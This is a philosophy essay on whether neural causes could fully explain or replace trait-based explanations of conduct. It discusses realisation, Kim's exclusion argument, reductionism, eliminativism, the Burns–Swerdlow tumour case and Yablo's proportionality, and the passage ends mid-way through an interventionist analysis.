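# Can Neural Causes Fully Explain a Person's Traits and Actions?

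## The question and the terms it needs

People commonly explain what someone did by citing the person's character or motives. A biographer attributes a quarrel to pride, and a judge asks whether a thief stole from greed or from fear of a creditor. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that magistrates, novelists, employers and friends settle such questions daily and know how to correct their mistakes. Neuroscientists explain the same conduct in terms of neurons, the chemicals that pass between them and the muscles they drive. Philosophers of mind ask whether these explanations could replace those that cite character or motives, though part of the answer depends on what neuroscientists and psychologists find.

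### Two acts, each described twice

A man kills an acquaintance who is about to expose him as a fraud in front of their friends. People who know him explain the killing by a trait, his inability to bear humiliation. They say he has left jobs and marriages to escape it, and this time he killed. A neural explanation of the same act would start with sound reaching his ears and triggering activity in his auditory cortex. That activity spreads through the amygdala and the frontal lobes, cells in the motor cortex fire, nerve endings release acetylcholine at the muscles, and his arm comes down.

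Suppose a man pledges a large sum to a hospital at a public dinner. We can explain the pledge by his traits, since he wants to impress people and gives where they will see him do it. We can also describe its neural causes. Light from the faces around the table triggers activity in his visual cortex, which spreads through the striatum and the frontal lobes. His motor cortex then fires, and his hand signs the card.

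Both men are invented, and both neural stories sketch what a finished neuroscience might supply. The double description is familiar, and Medical Xpress (2014) gives a popular version. Brian has made a promise, and he can either watch a film or reach for his car keys. If he chooses the film, the neurons that turn his head towards it fire; if he chooses to leave, other neurons fire and his hand goes to the keys. The article concludes that Brian's desires and choices affect what his brain does, and that re-describing them as brain states does not change his responsibility. Many philosophers would accept the double description and still ask what justifies saying that Brian's desire, as a desire, helped cause what he did.

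### Dispositions, traits and motives

A disposition is a property defined by what its bearer would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, so it is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard. A trait is a person's lasting disposition to want, feel and act in certain ways in certain circumstances. The murderer's disposition to avoid humiliation is a trait, and he has it even when he is asleep.

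It is easy to confuse motives with traits, as Ryle did. He held that to say a man boasted from vanity is to say that the boast fits a law-like statement about him: whenever he sees a chance of winning the admiration and envy of others, he does whatever he thinks will win them. The same statement, with "gave" in place of "boasted", describes the benefactor. Alvarez (2015), in *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions*, takes up an objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe that a person can act from vanity once without being vain. Alvarez adds that traits depend on motives, since nobody counts as generous until generosity has moved him often enough, and that people sometimes act out of character.

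In her own example, John joins a tennis club. Saying that he joined because he is very ambitious gives his motive and also credits him with a trait, while saying that his motive was ambition means only that he joined to get ahead. On her account, a motive is a pattern that relates a goal, a belief and an act. The benefactor, for example, made the pledge to gain admiration and believed that it would, or might, do so.

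A motive also differs from a reason, because people can act for the same reason but from different motives. Someone who gives a patient a lethal overdose because the patient has a painful chronic condition may do it from compassion or, if she stands to inherit, from greed. Two donors might both give because the hospital needs a new wing, one wanting to help the sick and the other wanting his name over the door.

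The two cases as usually stated ("he killed to avoid humiliation", "he gave to impress") therefore describe motives. They describe traits only if we also assume that each man is generally like this, and the argument below requires that assumption.

### Realisation, supervenience and identity

A physical state realises a trait on a given occasion when it makes it the case that the trait is present. In the benefactor, the realiser would presumably be something lasting, such as the pattern and strength of his neural connections, because he stays vain even when he is thinking about something else. The burst of firing just before he signs is at most the trait in operation. Metaphysicians still disagree about what exactly realisation is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*.

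Multiple realisation occurs when physical states of different kinds realise the same trait. If a second donor is just as eager to impress as the first, but because of quite different neural connections, the trait is multiply realised. Philosophers distinguish this from multiple realisab*ility*, which requires only a possible case, such as a Martian who is just as eager to impress but has green slime for a brain.

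Supervenience is the thesis that there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. If the murderer had been indifferent to ridicule, something physical would have had to differ too. The thesis doesn't require the reverse, so two men could differ physically and still share the trait. Many philosophers hold that mental states supervene on physical states but are not identical to them. In *My brain made me do it*, Christian List and Menzies call this combination "supervenience without identity" and treat it as the central claim of non-reductive physicalism.

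An identity claim can be stronger or weaker, depending on whether it concerns types or tokens. The string "1 1 2" contains two types of numeral and three tokens, because the type 1 occurs twice. In the same way, according to LibreTexts' *The Brain State Identity Theory*, a belief that many people share is a type, and one person's own belief is a token of it. A type identity theorist about traits would claim that the disposition to avoid humiliation is identical with a certain kind of neural state, the same kind in everyone who has it. Token identity is the weaker claim that this murderer's disposition is identical with some physical state of his, while another man's may be identical with a different kind of state.

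### The argument in steps

With these terms one can set out the argument that neural explanations cannot replace explanations by trait.

1. Many kinds of physical state can realise one trait.
2. One kind of physical state can realise many traits.
3. To locate a trait in the brain without loss, one needs a one-to-one match between the trait and a kind of physical state.
4. So nobody can locate traits in the brain without loss.
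5. So neural explanations cannot replace explanations by trait.

T stands for the disposition to avoid humiliation, and N for a kind of neural state. A one-to-one match requires that a person has T if and only if he is in N. The first step is to deny that everyone who has T is in N, so an observer who knew the trait could not infer the neural state. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made this kind of step famous in the 1960s and 1970s, usually with pain as the example. The second step is to deny that everyone in N has T, so an observer could not infer the trait from the neural state either. Either denial is enough to rule out a one-to-one match, so a critic who wants to block the argument at this stage has to answer both.

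The claim that one state can realise many traits has two readings. On the first, a single state realises several traits at once in one man, as when the same pattern of connections makes the benefactor both vain and competitive. An observer could still infer both traits from the state. To defeat that inference, the argument needs a stronger reading, on which the same state realises a dread of humiliation in one man and a different trait, such as a fierce loyalty to his family's name, in another. This stronger reading conflicts with supervenience if only physical differences inside the skull count.

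Externalists, who hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on its owner's surroundings and history, still have a reason to accept the stronger reading. An essay from Philosophy Press argues that neuroscience can in principle provide only part of the explanation of persons and their characters, because distinguishing a thought of a chair from a thought of a book requires mentioning the chair and the book, which are outside the thinker's head.

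Colquhoun's argument in *Mislocation of Mind* concerns belief rather than traits. He claims that a belief can remain the same while the neural state varies. Conversely, if two people had identical neural configurations but only one took an umbrella, they would not share a belief, because behaviour, not the neural state, is the criterion for belief. He still grants that neural descriptions can help explain how behaviour comes about, how it varies and how one might alter it.

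### Three questions that the argument can run together

The argument concerns identity and explanation as well as causes. People who resist its conclusion often point out that neurons move the body, but this addresses only the question about causes.

**Does every bodily movement have a sufficient physical cause?** Philosophers usually approach this question through the completeness of the physical, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) states as "every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause." On this principle, you could trace the benefactor's signature back through his muscles, nerves and brain without needing anything non-physical to complete the causal history. For present purposes, one could restrict the principle to effects inside the human body, or weaken it so that physical causes only fix the probabilities of their effects. Some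 writers instead strengthen it by adding that nothing non-physical causes anything physical.

The main support for completeness is inductive. Physicists have found the causes of a great many events without needing to appeal to a distinct mental force, and defenders of completeness think it very unlikely that explaining the remaining events will require one. They make a similar case for neurophysiology. Some also appeal to the conservation of energy, but this support is weaker because conservation laws do not determine which kinds of energy exist. C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without changing the amount. Other critics challenge the principle itself. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if completeness threatens our ordinary practice of explaining acts by mental states, we should give up completeness, and Robin Hendry has claimed to find signs in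 chemistry that some wholes act on their parts.

**Are traits identical with neural states?** If completeness is true, several different accounts of the benefactor are still possible. His vanity may be the neural state that moves his hand, or a distinct property that this state realises. It may be a by-product of neural activity that has no effects of its own, a view known as epiphenomenalism. He may even have an immaterial soul whose decision also causes the signature, since a sufficient physical cause does not by itself rule out a second cause.

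Ruling out the extra cause requires a further premise, that physical effects do not systematically have two sufficient causes. Two assassins may happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment, but most philosophers find it absurd to suppose that a coincidence of that sort lies behind every human action. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument applies a related premise to traits and other mental properties, even when neural states realise them. Such a premise goes beyond completeness, so its opponents can reject it and still accept completeness.

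**Could neural explanations replace explanations by trait?** If neuroscientists had a full record of the neural causes of the pledge, they could explain why the man's hand moved as it did. It is a separate question whether they could also explain, without appealing to a desire to impress, why he gives little when the gift is anonymous and why other people like him do the same.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar point with the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what he saw and what he intends can predict that he will dial 1 again. Pylyshyn argued that a physiological account links only one way of learning the emergency number to one sequence of muscle contractions, and so misses the generalisation that covers every such caller. A defender of neural explanation can answer that a complete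 account of this caller's brain would also predict the last digit. The two sides then disagree about what an explanation has to cover beyond the single case, which a complete account of this caller's brain would not settle.

One can also doubt that neural explanations are the better ones without finding a gap in the physical causes. Eronen and Bringmann use the roundworm *C. elegans* to argue that good lower-level explanations of behaviour are extremely hard to find even in so simple an animal, while context and behaviour remain the best sources of powerful predictions. They conclude that theories that explain or predict human behaviour should build on the psychological and behavioural levels. Their argument could hold even if every movement of the worm had a sufficient physical cause.

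### Reduction, elimination and replacement

Some writers who expect neuroscience to absorb psychology expect a reduction, which means showing that a higher-level property or law is nothing beyond a lower-level one, though the higher-level one survives. For example, physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, but they did not conclude that gases have no temperature. If neuroscientists reduced the murderer's trait to a pattern of neural connections, it would still be true that he killed to avoid humiliation.

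Elimination means dropping a higher-level description on the grounds that it is false or explains nothing. For example, physicians stopped explaining seizures by demonic possession, and they did not try to identify the demon with something in the brain. In a glossary of positions on free will, Roskies (2006) defines eliminativism as the expectation that science will show everyday psychological concepts, such as belief and desire, to be false or to explain nothing. An eliminativist about traits would say that the murderer never had a disposition to avoid humiliation, or that citing it explains nothing.

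Replacement is the claim that, in practice, we could use neural explanations instead of trait-level ones and still explain everything the trait-level ones did. A trait might reduce to a neural state even if no one could make this substitution, for instance because the neural description was too long for any human to use. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland are the best-known advocates of a neuroscientific successor to everyday psychology, and a critical essay in The New Atlantis gives an example of how its language might sound at home: "My dopamine levels need lifting. Pour me a Chardonnay." According to the essay, such talk leaves out the human reason for the low mood, such as the failure to get one's favoured candidate appointed to a post. This is an objection to replacement, and someone could accept it and still believe that the low mood is a state of the brain.

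These distinctions show that the last step of the argument relies on an assumption. The argument moves from "nobody can locate traits in the brain without loss" to "neural explanations cannot replace explanations by trait". This follows only if replacing explanations by trait requires locating each trait in the brain. A reductionist would normally accept that condition, but an eliminativist would not, because she thinks there are no traits to locate and so nothing to lose.

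### Four positions

The dispute remains active. *Evidence for reductionist or anti-reductionist approaches of mental processing*, a collection edited by Strappini, Couch and colleagues (2024), includes a paper by William Bechtel on explanations of cognition that end in neurochemistry, and another by John Bickle and André De Sousa on how new research tools might dissolve the opposition between reductionists and their critics. Most answers to the question about traits take one of four positions.

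- **Neural sufficiency.** The neural causes of an act are enough to explain it, and a trait is either identical with some of those causes or has nothing left to do.
- **Difference-making.** The trait is a genuine cause in its own right, because the act depends on the trait and would have happened even if the neural details had been somewhat different.
- **Reasons.** To explain an act by a trait or motive is to show what the agent saw in doing it, and an account of neural causes, however complete, does not attempt that task.
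- **Multilevel mechanism.** Traits have explanations in terms of organised parts and their activities at several levels, from molecules up to the person in a social setting, and no single level is enough by itself.

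## The case that neural causes are enough

People who think neural causes are enough often start from a premise their opponents accept, that traits and motives make people do things. In the 1960s, David Lewis and David Armstrong argued from this premise that mental states are brain states. Jaegwon Kim later argued that anyone who denies that mental states are brain states must also give up the claim that they move the body. None of the three wanted people to stop talking about pride or greed. John Bickle, however, wants explanations from cellular and molecular biology to replace those from psychology, and Paul and Patricia Churchland expect much of our everyday talk about the mind to prove false.

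### A trait as whatever fills a causal role

Armstrong took a mental state to be a state of the person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, 2020, *Materialism, Then and Now*). We identify the state by what it does, and scientists find out which state does it. If they find that a neural state does it, the mental state is that neural state.

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, compares this to finding out how a bicycle lock works. By definition, a combination lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes and that typically makes the lock open at a gentle pull. We can know this without looking inside a lock. Suppose someone takes one apart and finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which makes the lock open at a gentle pull. Lewis concludes that, for these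 locks, having the slots in line and being unlocked are the same state.

The argument about the mind has two premises. The first is that an experience is defined by its causal role, so whatever has the typical causes and effects of pain is pain. The second is that physics and the sciences built on it can explain every physical event without appealing to anything non-physical. The effects that define experiences include bodily movements, which are physical events. So whatever fills the role of an experience must be physical, and Lewis could think of no physical candidates other than neural states. He admitted that scientists were far from showing that neural states fill these roles.

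Lewis was writing about experiences, and a trait is a disposition, but he suggests how to extend the argument. He regarded a "pure" disposition as a fiction and thought that ascribing one only states a regularity. This is close to what Ryle thought we do when we call a man vain. Lewis recommended treating a disposition instead as a state with a causal role. The murderer's trait would then be an inner state that the prospect of exposure sets off and that typically leads him to lie, leave or attack. Armstrong held a similar view of dispositions in general. He thought a glass is fragile only if some underlying structure makes it break when struck.

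Lewis's account handles two cases better than Ryle's. A man with total paralysis could dread humiliation for the rest of his life and never show it, and a perfect actor could show every sign of a dread he did not have. Both cases are a problem for someone who defines the trait by conduct. Lewis can say that the inner state is present in the paralysed man and absent in the actor. He defines the state by its *typical* causes and effects, so a few exceptions are consistent with his definition.

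The argument is weaker for traits than for locks in one respect. A lock has a single row of discs, but there may be no single neural state that caused everything the murderer's dread has led him to do over decades, including resigning from jobs, ending marriages and killing someone. If several states caused these actions, the trait might be identical with some complicated combination of them, or nothing might fill the causal role that people ordinarily assign to the trait.

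But if there is such a state, someone who says that the man killed from dread of humiliation has already cited the neural cause under another name. Lewis kept the everyday description, and in *Reduction of Mind* he calls himself a realist about mind as well as a reductive materialist. He also accepted that mental and neural descriptions differ in sense even when they refer to the same state, since one gives the state's role and the other its details. This difference affects whether neural descriptions can replace mental ones. Someone who knows only that the lock's slots are in line doesn't yet know that it will open. Likewise, someone who heard a full description of the murderer's neural connections might not learn that they make a man flee ridicule.

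### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim argued that non-reductive physicalists, for whom traits depend on neural states without being identical with them, cannot consistently treat traits as causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the difficulty as a set of four principles that seem plausible individually but inconsistent together. Applied to the murderer, they are:

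1. His dread of humiliation caused the blow.
2. The blow had a sufficient physical cause, namely the neural activity that drove his arm.
3. His dread is distinct from any neural state, including the one that realises it.
4. No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

In support of mental causation, Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have one reason for doing something but do it for another. A student might want to impress the teacher but ask a question because he wants to know the answer. The natural way to explain the difference is to say that only one of these desires caused him to ask. The second claim, that the action has a physical cause, follows from the completeness of the physical. The third, that mental causes are distinct from physical ones, usually rests on multiple realisation.

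The exclusion principle in the fourth claim has two qualifications. "At a given time" makes an exception for chains of causes. The acquaintance's threat and the later firing in the motor cortex can both be sufficient for the blow because one leads to the other. A trait and the neural state that realises it exist at the same time, so they do not form such a chain. "Genuine overdetermination" covers coincidences such as the two assassins who shoot at the same moment. Their shots are independent causes, whereas the murderer's dread depends on his neural state.

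Someone could resist the argument by saying that the dread was only a partial cause of the blow, which the principle as worded allows. Kim therefore relied on a stronger version, on which an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at that time, even a partial one. This version needs more defence, because a mental cause that depends on a neural one, unlike a second assassin's shot, would not accompany it by coincidence.

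If we accept completeness and the stronger exclusion principle, then either the murderer's dread is identical with a neural state or it did nothing to bring about the blow. Sleeping pills illustrate the choice. One brand puts people to sleep because it contains secobarbital, and another because it contains phenobarbital. If being sleep-inducing is a property over and above a pill's chemistry, that property seems to play no part in causing sleep.

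On Kim's view, hunger is identical to one physiological state in one animal and to another in a shark, and the concept "hunger" applies to both without naming a property they share. The murderer's dread would then be identical to a neural state of his, and another man's dread might be a different neural state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a drawback of this kind of solution: we have to stop thinking of pain, for example, as a single natural kind. Traits would raise a similar problem. When a biographer says that men who dread humiliation tend to lie about their past, she would be generalising over a collection of different states. How serious this is depends on how much the neural states vary from person to person.

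If the dread caused nothing, it is false that the man killed because of it, and a neural explanation should replace the trait-level one. If the dread is a neural state, it did cause the blow, and the trait-level explanation is true. Philosophers who see causes as difference-makers deny that we must choose between these options, because they reject the exclusion principle.

Kim also proposed that no event has more than one "complete and independent explanation". This principle supports neuroscience less than it might seem to, because it excludes only independent explanations. If the murderer's dread depends on his neural state, an explanation that cites the dread is not independent of the neural one. Kim also suggested that two explanations are one if they refer to the same causal relation. Ausonio Marras objected that "the earthquake caused the collapse" explains why a building fell, while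 "the event that caused the collapse caused the collapse" does not, though both refer to the same causal relation. If Marras is right, showing that the trait and the neural state are the same cause would not show that either description can replace the other in an explanation.

### Whether biology and chemistry would lose their causes too

The most common objection to the exclusion argument is that it would rule out more than mental causes. If neural activity is sufficient for the blow and so excludes the man's dread as a cause, then the chemistry of the neurons is presumably sufficient too and excludes the neural activity. Particle physics would in turn exclude the chemistry. Ned Block added that if physics has no bottom level, there may be no causes anywhere, since each level would lose its causal powers to the one below. This is awkward for anyone who thinks neural causes are enough, because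 that view requires neurons to be causes.

Kim initially answered that the relation between mind and brain differs from the relation between a whole and its parts. A mental property and its neural realiser belong to the same thing, the person or the brain, and so they compete as causes, whereas a neuron and its molecules are different things with different powers. A 10 kg table can push a scale to 10 kg, which neither its 6 kg top nor its 4 kg pedestal can do alone, so neither part excludes the table as a cause. Critics reply that the table should be compared with its top and pedestal together, since those two are enough to push the scale to 10 kg and the table doesn't add another 10 kg.

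His other answer was to identify the properties of the whole with the properties and relations of its parts. The table's weight is then the combined weight of top and pedestal, and a neuron's firing is many molecules moving in a certain pattern. No cause excludes another, because there is only one cause at each step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. A water molecule is one thing, while its atoms and the bonds between them are many, and it is hard to see how one thing could be identical with many. A whole can also survive a change of parts, as a bicycle remains the same bicycle after its owner fits a different make of tyre.

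The second answer seems better, but it gives no reason to count neurons as causes and not traits. If a neuron keeps its causal powers by being identical with molecules in a certain arrangement, the murderer's dread could keep its powers in the same way, by being identical with neurons in a certain arrangement. If instead the neuron is distinct from its molecules and still a cause, then the exclusion principle is false, and the dread can also be a cause while being distinct from neurons. A defender of neural sufficiency would need a reason to treat the two cases differently, most likely that psychology reduces less smoothly than physiology does. Kim's argument still has some force. Someone who says that a trait is both distinct from its realiser and a cause still has to explain *how* it acts, and pointing out that biologists and chemists face the same question doesn't answer it.

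### Bickle and the molecules of memory

Lewis and Kim left it to scientists to find the states that fill mental roles. John Bickle argued in *Philosophy and Neuroscience: A Ruthlessly Reductive Account* (2003) that scientists had already done so for memory consolidation, the process by which a new, fragile memory becomes stable over time. Psychologists had long known about consolidation, and Bickle claimed that neuroscientists could now explain it in terms of molecules.

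The explanation starts with long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between two neurons after repeated stimulation. When the first cell releases glutamate and the second is already strongly active, a type of receptor on the second cell opens and lets in calcium. The calcium sets off reactions that strengthen the connection for one to a few hours, using proteins the cell already has. With repeated stimulation, the enzyme protein kinase A also moves into the cell's nucleus and activates CREB, a protein that switches on certain genes. The cell then makes new proteins, which stabilise the connection and help it grow. On Bickle's account, the early phase corresponds to short-term memory and the later phase, which needs CREB, to long-term memory.

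Bourtchuladze and colleagues (1994) tested the link in mice that lacked two forms of CREB. They gave the mice a foot shock in a particular setting and later measured how long they froze when put back there. The mice froze about as much as normal mice half an hour after training, but much less a day later. They could evidently learn, feel the shock and freeze, so they seemed to have trouble keeping the memory. Bickle thinks reduction consists of experiments like this, in which a scientist changes a molecule, observes what happens to behaviour, and fills in the steps between. Once that is done, he thinks, psychological explanations remain useful for finding and describing phenomena but no longer explain them.

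The main objection is that CREB explains why a memory lasts but not what it is a memory of. Much the same molecular cascade presumably operates when a boy remembers his classmates laughing at him and when he remembers the way to school. To explain why he becomes a man who dreads exposure, one would have to say which connections grew stronger and what role they play in his life. Like those who favour mechanisms at several levels, Bickle's critics conclude that the explanation must include circuits, whole organisms and their surroundings as well as molecules.

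A reductionist can partly answer this, because experimenters can sometimes manipulate one memory without relying on a process common to all memories. Han and colleagues (2009) raised CREB levels in a small set of cells in the amygdala of mice, which made those cells more likely to take part in storing a new fear memory. When the researchers killed the same cells after training, the mice largely lost the fear. However, they knew which memory they had disrupted because they had trained the mice, and a mouse's fear of a tone is very different from a man's lifelong disposition to avoid humiliation. Bickle's case is strongest for the capacity to retain memories, and for traits it is only a proposal for research.

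### The Churchlands and elimination

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis treated everyday psychology as a folk science, a theory that defines mental states by their roles. Paul Churchland agreed that it was a theory but argued that it was probably a bad one. If he is right, looking for the neural state that fills the role of dreading humiliation may be like looking for phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off.

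Paul Churchland gave three reasons to doubt everyday psychology in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). First, it explains very little about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone manages to hit a moving car with a snowball. Second, it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and people now apply it to fewer things; they no longer explain the wind by its anger, for example. Third, it fits poorly with the rest of science, whereas physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly support one another. Patricia Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy* (1986), put more emphasis on psychology and neuroscience developing together and correcting each other. She left open how much of our present psychological vocabulary will survive, and some concepts might be revised instead of discarded.

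The usual reply is that everyday psychology works too well to be radically false. Jerry Fodor gave the example of a stranger who telephones to invite him to lecture in another state. They agree on a flight, and when he gets off the plane, the stranger is there to meet him. Anyone who knows what they said on the phone can predict this. An eliminativist can answer that false theories sometimes predict well, as Ptolemy's astronomy did. But scientists gave up Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory when they had better theories, and no neuroscientist can yet predict who will be at the airport without using information about what people want and believe.

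The failures Churchland lists show only that everyday psychology is incomplete, since people who call a man vain are not trying to explain how he sleeps or throws snowballs. Showing that the murderer had no disposition to avoid humiliation would require evidence about traits in particular, such as evidence that people behave less consistently than trait words imply. That evidence would have to come largely from studies of behaviour. For now, elimination is a prediction about what neuroscientists will find.

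### A tumour and a change of conduct

Clinical cases offer more direct evidence that the brain shapes conduct. The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) described a 40-year-old schoolteacher who began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had used pornography since adolescence but said he had never before been attracted to children. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and doctors found that he walked unsteadily and could not copy simple drawings. A scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eye that helps people restrain impulses.

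After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges stopped. The man completed a treatment programme and some months later went home to his family. The following year his headaches came back and he secretly began to collect pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown. Surgeons removed it again, and the behaviour stopped.

The behaviour appeared with the tumour, stopped when it was removed, returned when it regrew and stopped again, all in one man with one upbringing and one set of genes. This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation between brain damage and bad conduct across many people. It is still a single case, and his doctors relied partly on his own account of his desires. Surgery was also not the only thing that changed, because he had been convicted and had lost his family. But those events do not easily explain why he relapsed when the tumour returned.

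The case leaves open whether desires are identical to neural states, since Lewis, a non-reductive physicalist and a believer in souls would all expect brain damage to change conduct. Lewis would say the tumour altered the neural state that the man's desires consist in. The non-reductive physicalist would say it altered the state that realised them, and the believer in souls could say it interfered with the organ through which the soul acts.

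The case also leaves open whether neural explanations can replace psychological ones. To say what the tumour did, Burns and Swerdlow had to describe urges, advances and a man who knew that what he was doing was wrong. His knowing this matters because the change can be described in two ways. He may have acquired a new desire, or he may have lost the ability to restrain one he already had, perhaps without recognising it. Burns and Swerdlow emphasised the loss of impulse control. Researchers can't tell which description is right from a scan showing a mass in the orbitofrontal cortex unless they have already studied how damage there usually affects what patients feel and do.

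Predictions of behaviour from damage to the frontal cortex are coarse at present, though a more detailed neuroscience might improve them. Carle and White (2024) report in *Free Agents vs. Determined* that, according to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, extensive damage there makes socially inappropriate behaviour predictable, but nobody can reliably predict whether the patient will become an "impulsive murderer" or merely be rude to a dinner host. Sapolsky adds, reasonably, that the damage can be a cause of the behaviour even if no one could have predicted it.

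### Arguments from causal history

Sapolsky's *Determined* (2023) applies this kind of evidence to everyone. He traces an act back from the neurons that produced it to that morning's hormones, and then to the person's childhood, time in the womb, genes and ancestral culture. He writes that people are nothing more than "the cumulative biological and environmental luck, over which we had no control". In one example, a graduate celebrates with her family while a man on the grounds crew collects the rubbish. Sapolsky says that if every factor outside their control were swapped, the man would be the one graduating.

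Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the murderer's dread of humiliation did nothing. His classmates' mockery may have caused the dread, and the dread may still have caused the blow. A history of how he came to dread humiliation explains why he has that trait, so it can hardly leave the trait out. John Martin Fischer makes a related objection about responsibility in his review of *Determined*. He says scientists' discovery of the causes of epilepsy rightly changed how we treat people who have seizures, but it doesn't follow that every causal history has the same significance. Some causal histories involve a person's capacity to weigh reasons, and others bypass it. That distinction also matters for explanation, because a seizure and a murder might both have complete neural causes even though only the murder has a motive.

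Sapolsky's history also includes causes that aren't neural, such as poverty, parenting and whether one's ancestors farmed or herded. Carle and White say that he rejects the idea that only molecules and neurons have causal force. In a message to them, he compared each distant influence to a silk thread and all of them together to a thick cable. If that is right, a purely neural explanation would leave out many of the causes he cares about. These influences did have to act through the man's brain to move his arm, but a description of his brain on the night of the murder would not be an account of his childhood.

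In *Criminal Acts and Basic Moral Equality* (2022), the law professor John Humbach argues that there is no evidence that intentions or desires move the body. Muscles contract because of signals from motor neurons, those neurons fire because of other neurons, and physiologists have found no point in this chain where an intention has an effect. An intention could have an effect, he says, only if the nervous system could detect its content, and nobody has found a way for it to do so. We believe in mental causes because we notice an intention and then a movement, but both could result from the same neural activity. He compares this belief to watching a carpenter hammer in a nail and concluding that something in the wood sucked it down.

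Humbach's evidence counts against mental states that are separate from the brain, but not against mental states that *are* brain states. On Lewis's view, a physiologist who finds the neural cause of a movement may have found the intention. Humbach mentions identity theory in a note but takes no position on it, because he is interested in moral responsibility and thinks a mental state that depends on physical processes would have no moral significance of its own. That may be a reason to change how courts punish people, but it isn't a reason to think the murderer's dread had no effect. Moreover, Humbach is concerned with conscious states such as intentions, whereas a person has traits even while asleep.

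Humbach concedes that neural explanations should not always replace mental ones. If someone asks why Carla left the party early, he writes, it would be absurd to answer by talking about her neurons. He compares mental explanations to a driving instructor's remark that pressing the brake pedal stops the car. That is all a learner needs to know, but a mechanic repairing the brakes needs to know how the pedal acts on the wheels. Humbach thinks that a court deciding whether someone deserves to suffer is in the mechanic's position, and that explanations by motive leave out the neural causes that matter to its decision. But the instructor's remark is true, and it is still useful to the learner even though the mechanic knows more.

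## The case that the trait makes the difference

In an example from Zenon Pylyshyn, a pedestrian sees a car crash and dials 9, then 1. He will dial 1 again however he learned the number and whichever finger he uses, but if he did not want help, he would put the phone down. Some philosophers conclude that his desire for help is a cause of his action, and a better candidate than the neural state that realises it, because whether he dials the last digit depends on whether he wants help and hardly at all on the neural details.

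Pylyshyn's own claim, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, is more modest. He asks why an audience has come to hear him speak. They came because they believed he would give a talk in that room at that time, and they would have stayed away if they had heard, from any source and in any words, that he had cancelled. Any of an unlimited number of announcements would have brought them. These announcements share a meaning, but nobody could pick them out by their physical properties. Pylyshyn accepts that physical processes moved each listener. He thinks the brain stores beliefs in physical codes, and that a code's physical form determines what it does on each occasion. But he argues that a scientist needs words like "belief" and "meaning" to state what the listeners have in common.

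Someone could accept all of this and still regard talk of beliefs and traits as a convenience. To conclude that a belief or trait is itself a cause, we need a theory of causation that allows a proposed cause to be too detailed.

### The pigeon and the shade of red

Stephen Yablo offered such a theory in *Mental Causation* (1992). In his example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things, pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. "Coloured" includes too little detail, since Sophie ignores green triangles, and "scarlet" includes too much.

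*Proportionality* (2021), a post on the Brains blog, points out that this can mean two things. Yablo claims that it is better to cite the red than the scarlet, and he also makes the stronger claim that the red caused the peck and the scarlet did not.

Scarlet and crimson are specific ways of being red, so philosophers call them determinates of red, and call red a determinable. *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism* (Harbecke 2013) quotes Yablo's definition, on which one property determines another if having the first is having the second "not simpliciter, but in a specific way". Nobody thinks that the triangle's being scarlet prevents its being red from having effects, so the exclusion principle seems to fail for colours and their shades. Yablo conjectures that mental properties are related to their neural realisers as colours are to their shades. If he is right, the murderer's neural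 state is a specific way of dreading humiliation, and neither excludes the other as a cause.

Critics have found differences between the two relations. Nothing can be scarlet and crimson in the same place at the same time, but a man could presumably have two neural states at once, either of which would be enough for his dread. Harbecke replies that Yablo uses colours mainly as an illustration, and that his theory concerns particular events and what is essential to them. For example, the sudden blocking of a valve has everything essential to the blocking, plus suddenness, and the two may have different effects. The murderer's neural event would include his dread in a similar way. But Harbecke thinks that once defenders of this kind of theory spell out the notions they rely on, the theory becomes a strong dualism, a strong monism or an unsatisfying neutrality between them.

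### Eight states of one man

A simple example shows what proportionality would mean for a trait. Suppose the murderer's brain can be in any of eight states, N1 to N8. He has the disposition to avoid humiliation in N1 to N4 and lacks it in N5 to N8. When insulted, he attacks in any of the states N1 to N4 and shrugs in any of the others. On the night of the killing, his brain is in N2.

If a researcher moved him from N2 to N3 just before the insult, she would change the realiser but leave the trait, and he would still attack. If she moved him from N2 to N6 instead, she would remove the trait, and he wouldn't attack. The attack depends much more on whether he has the trait than on whether he is in N2, because three of the seven alternatives to N2 lead to the same attack.

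James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) uses this sort of test to explain causation. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention changes X from outside without affecting Y except through X. Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) explains that an intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that it suspends the usual causes of X so that X depends only on the intervention. By this standard the trait seems to be a cause, because moving the man from N2 to N6 changes whether he attacks. N2 is also a cause, because the same move takes him out of N2.

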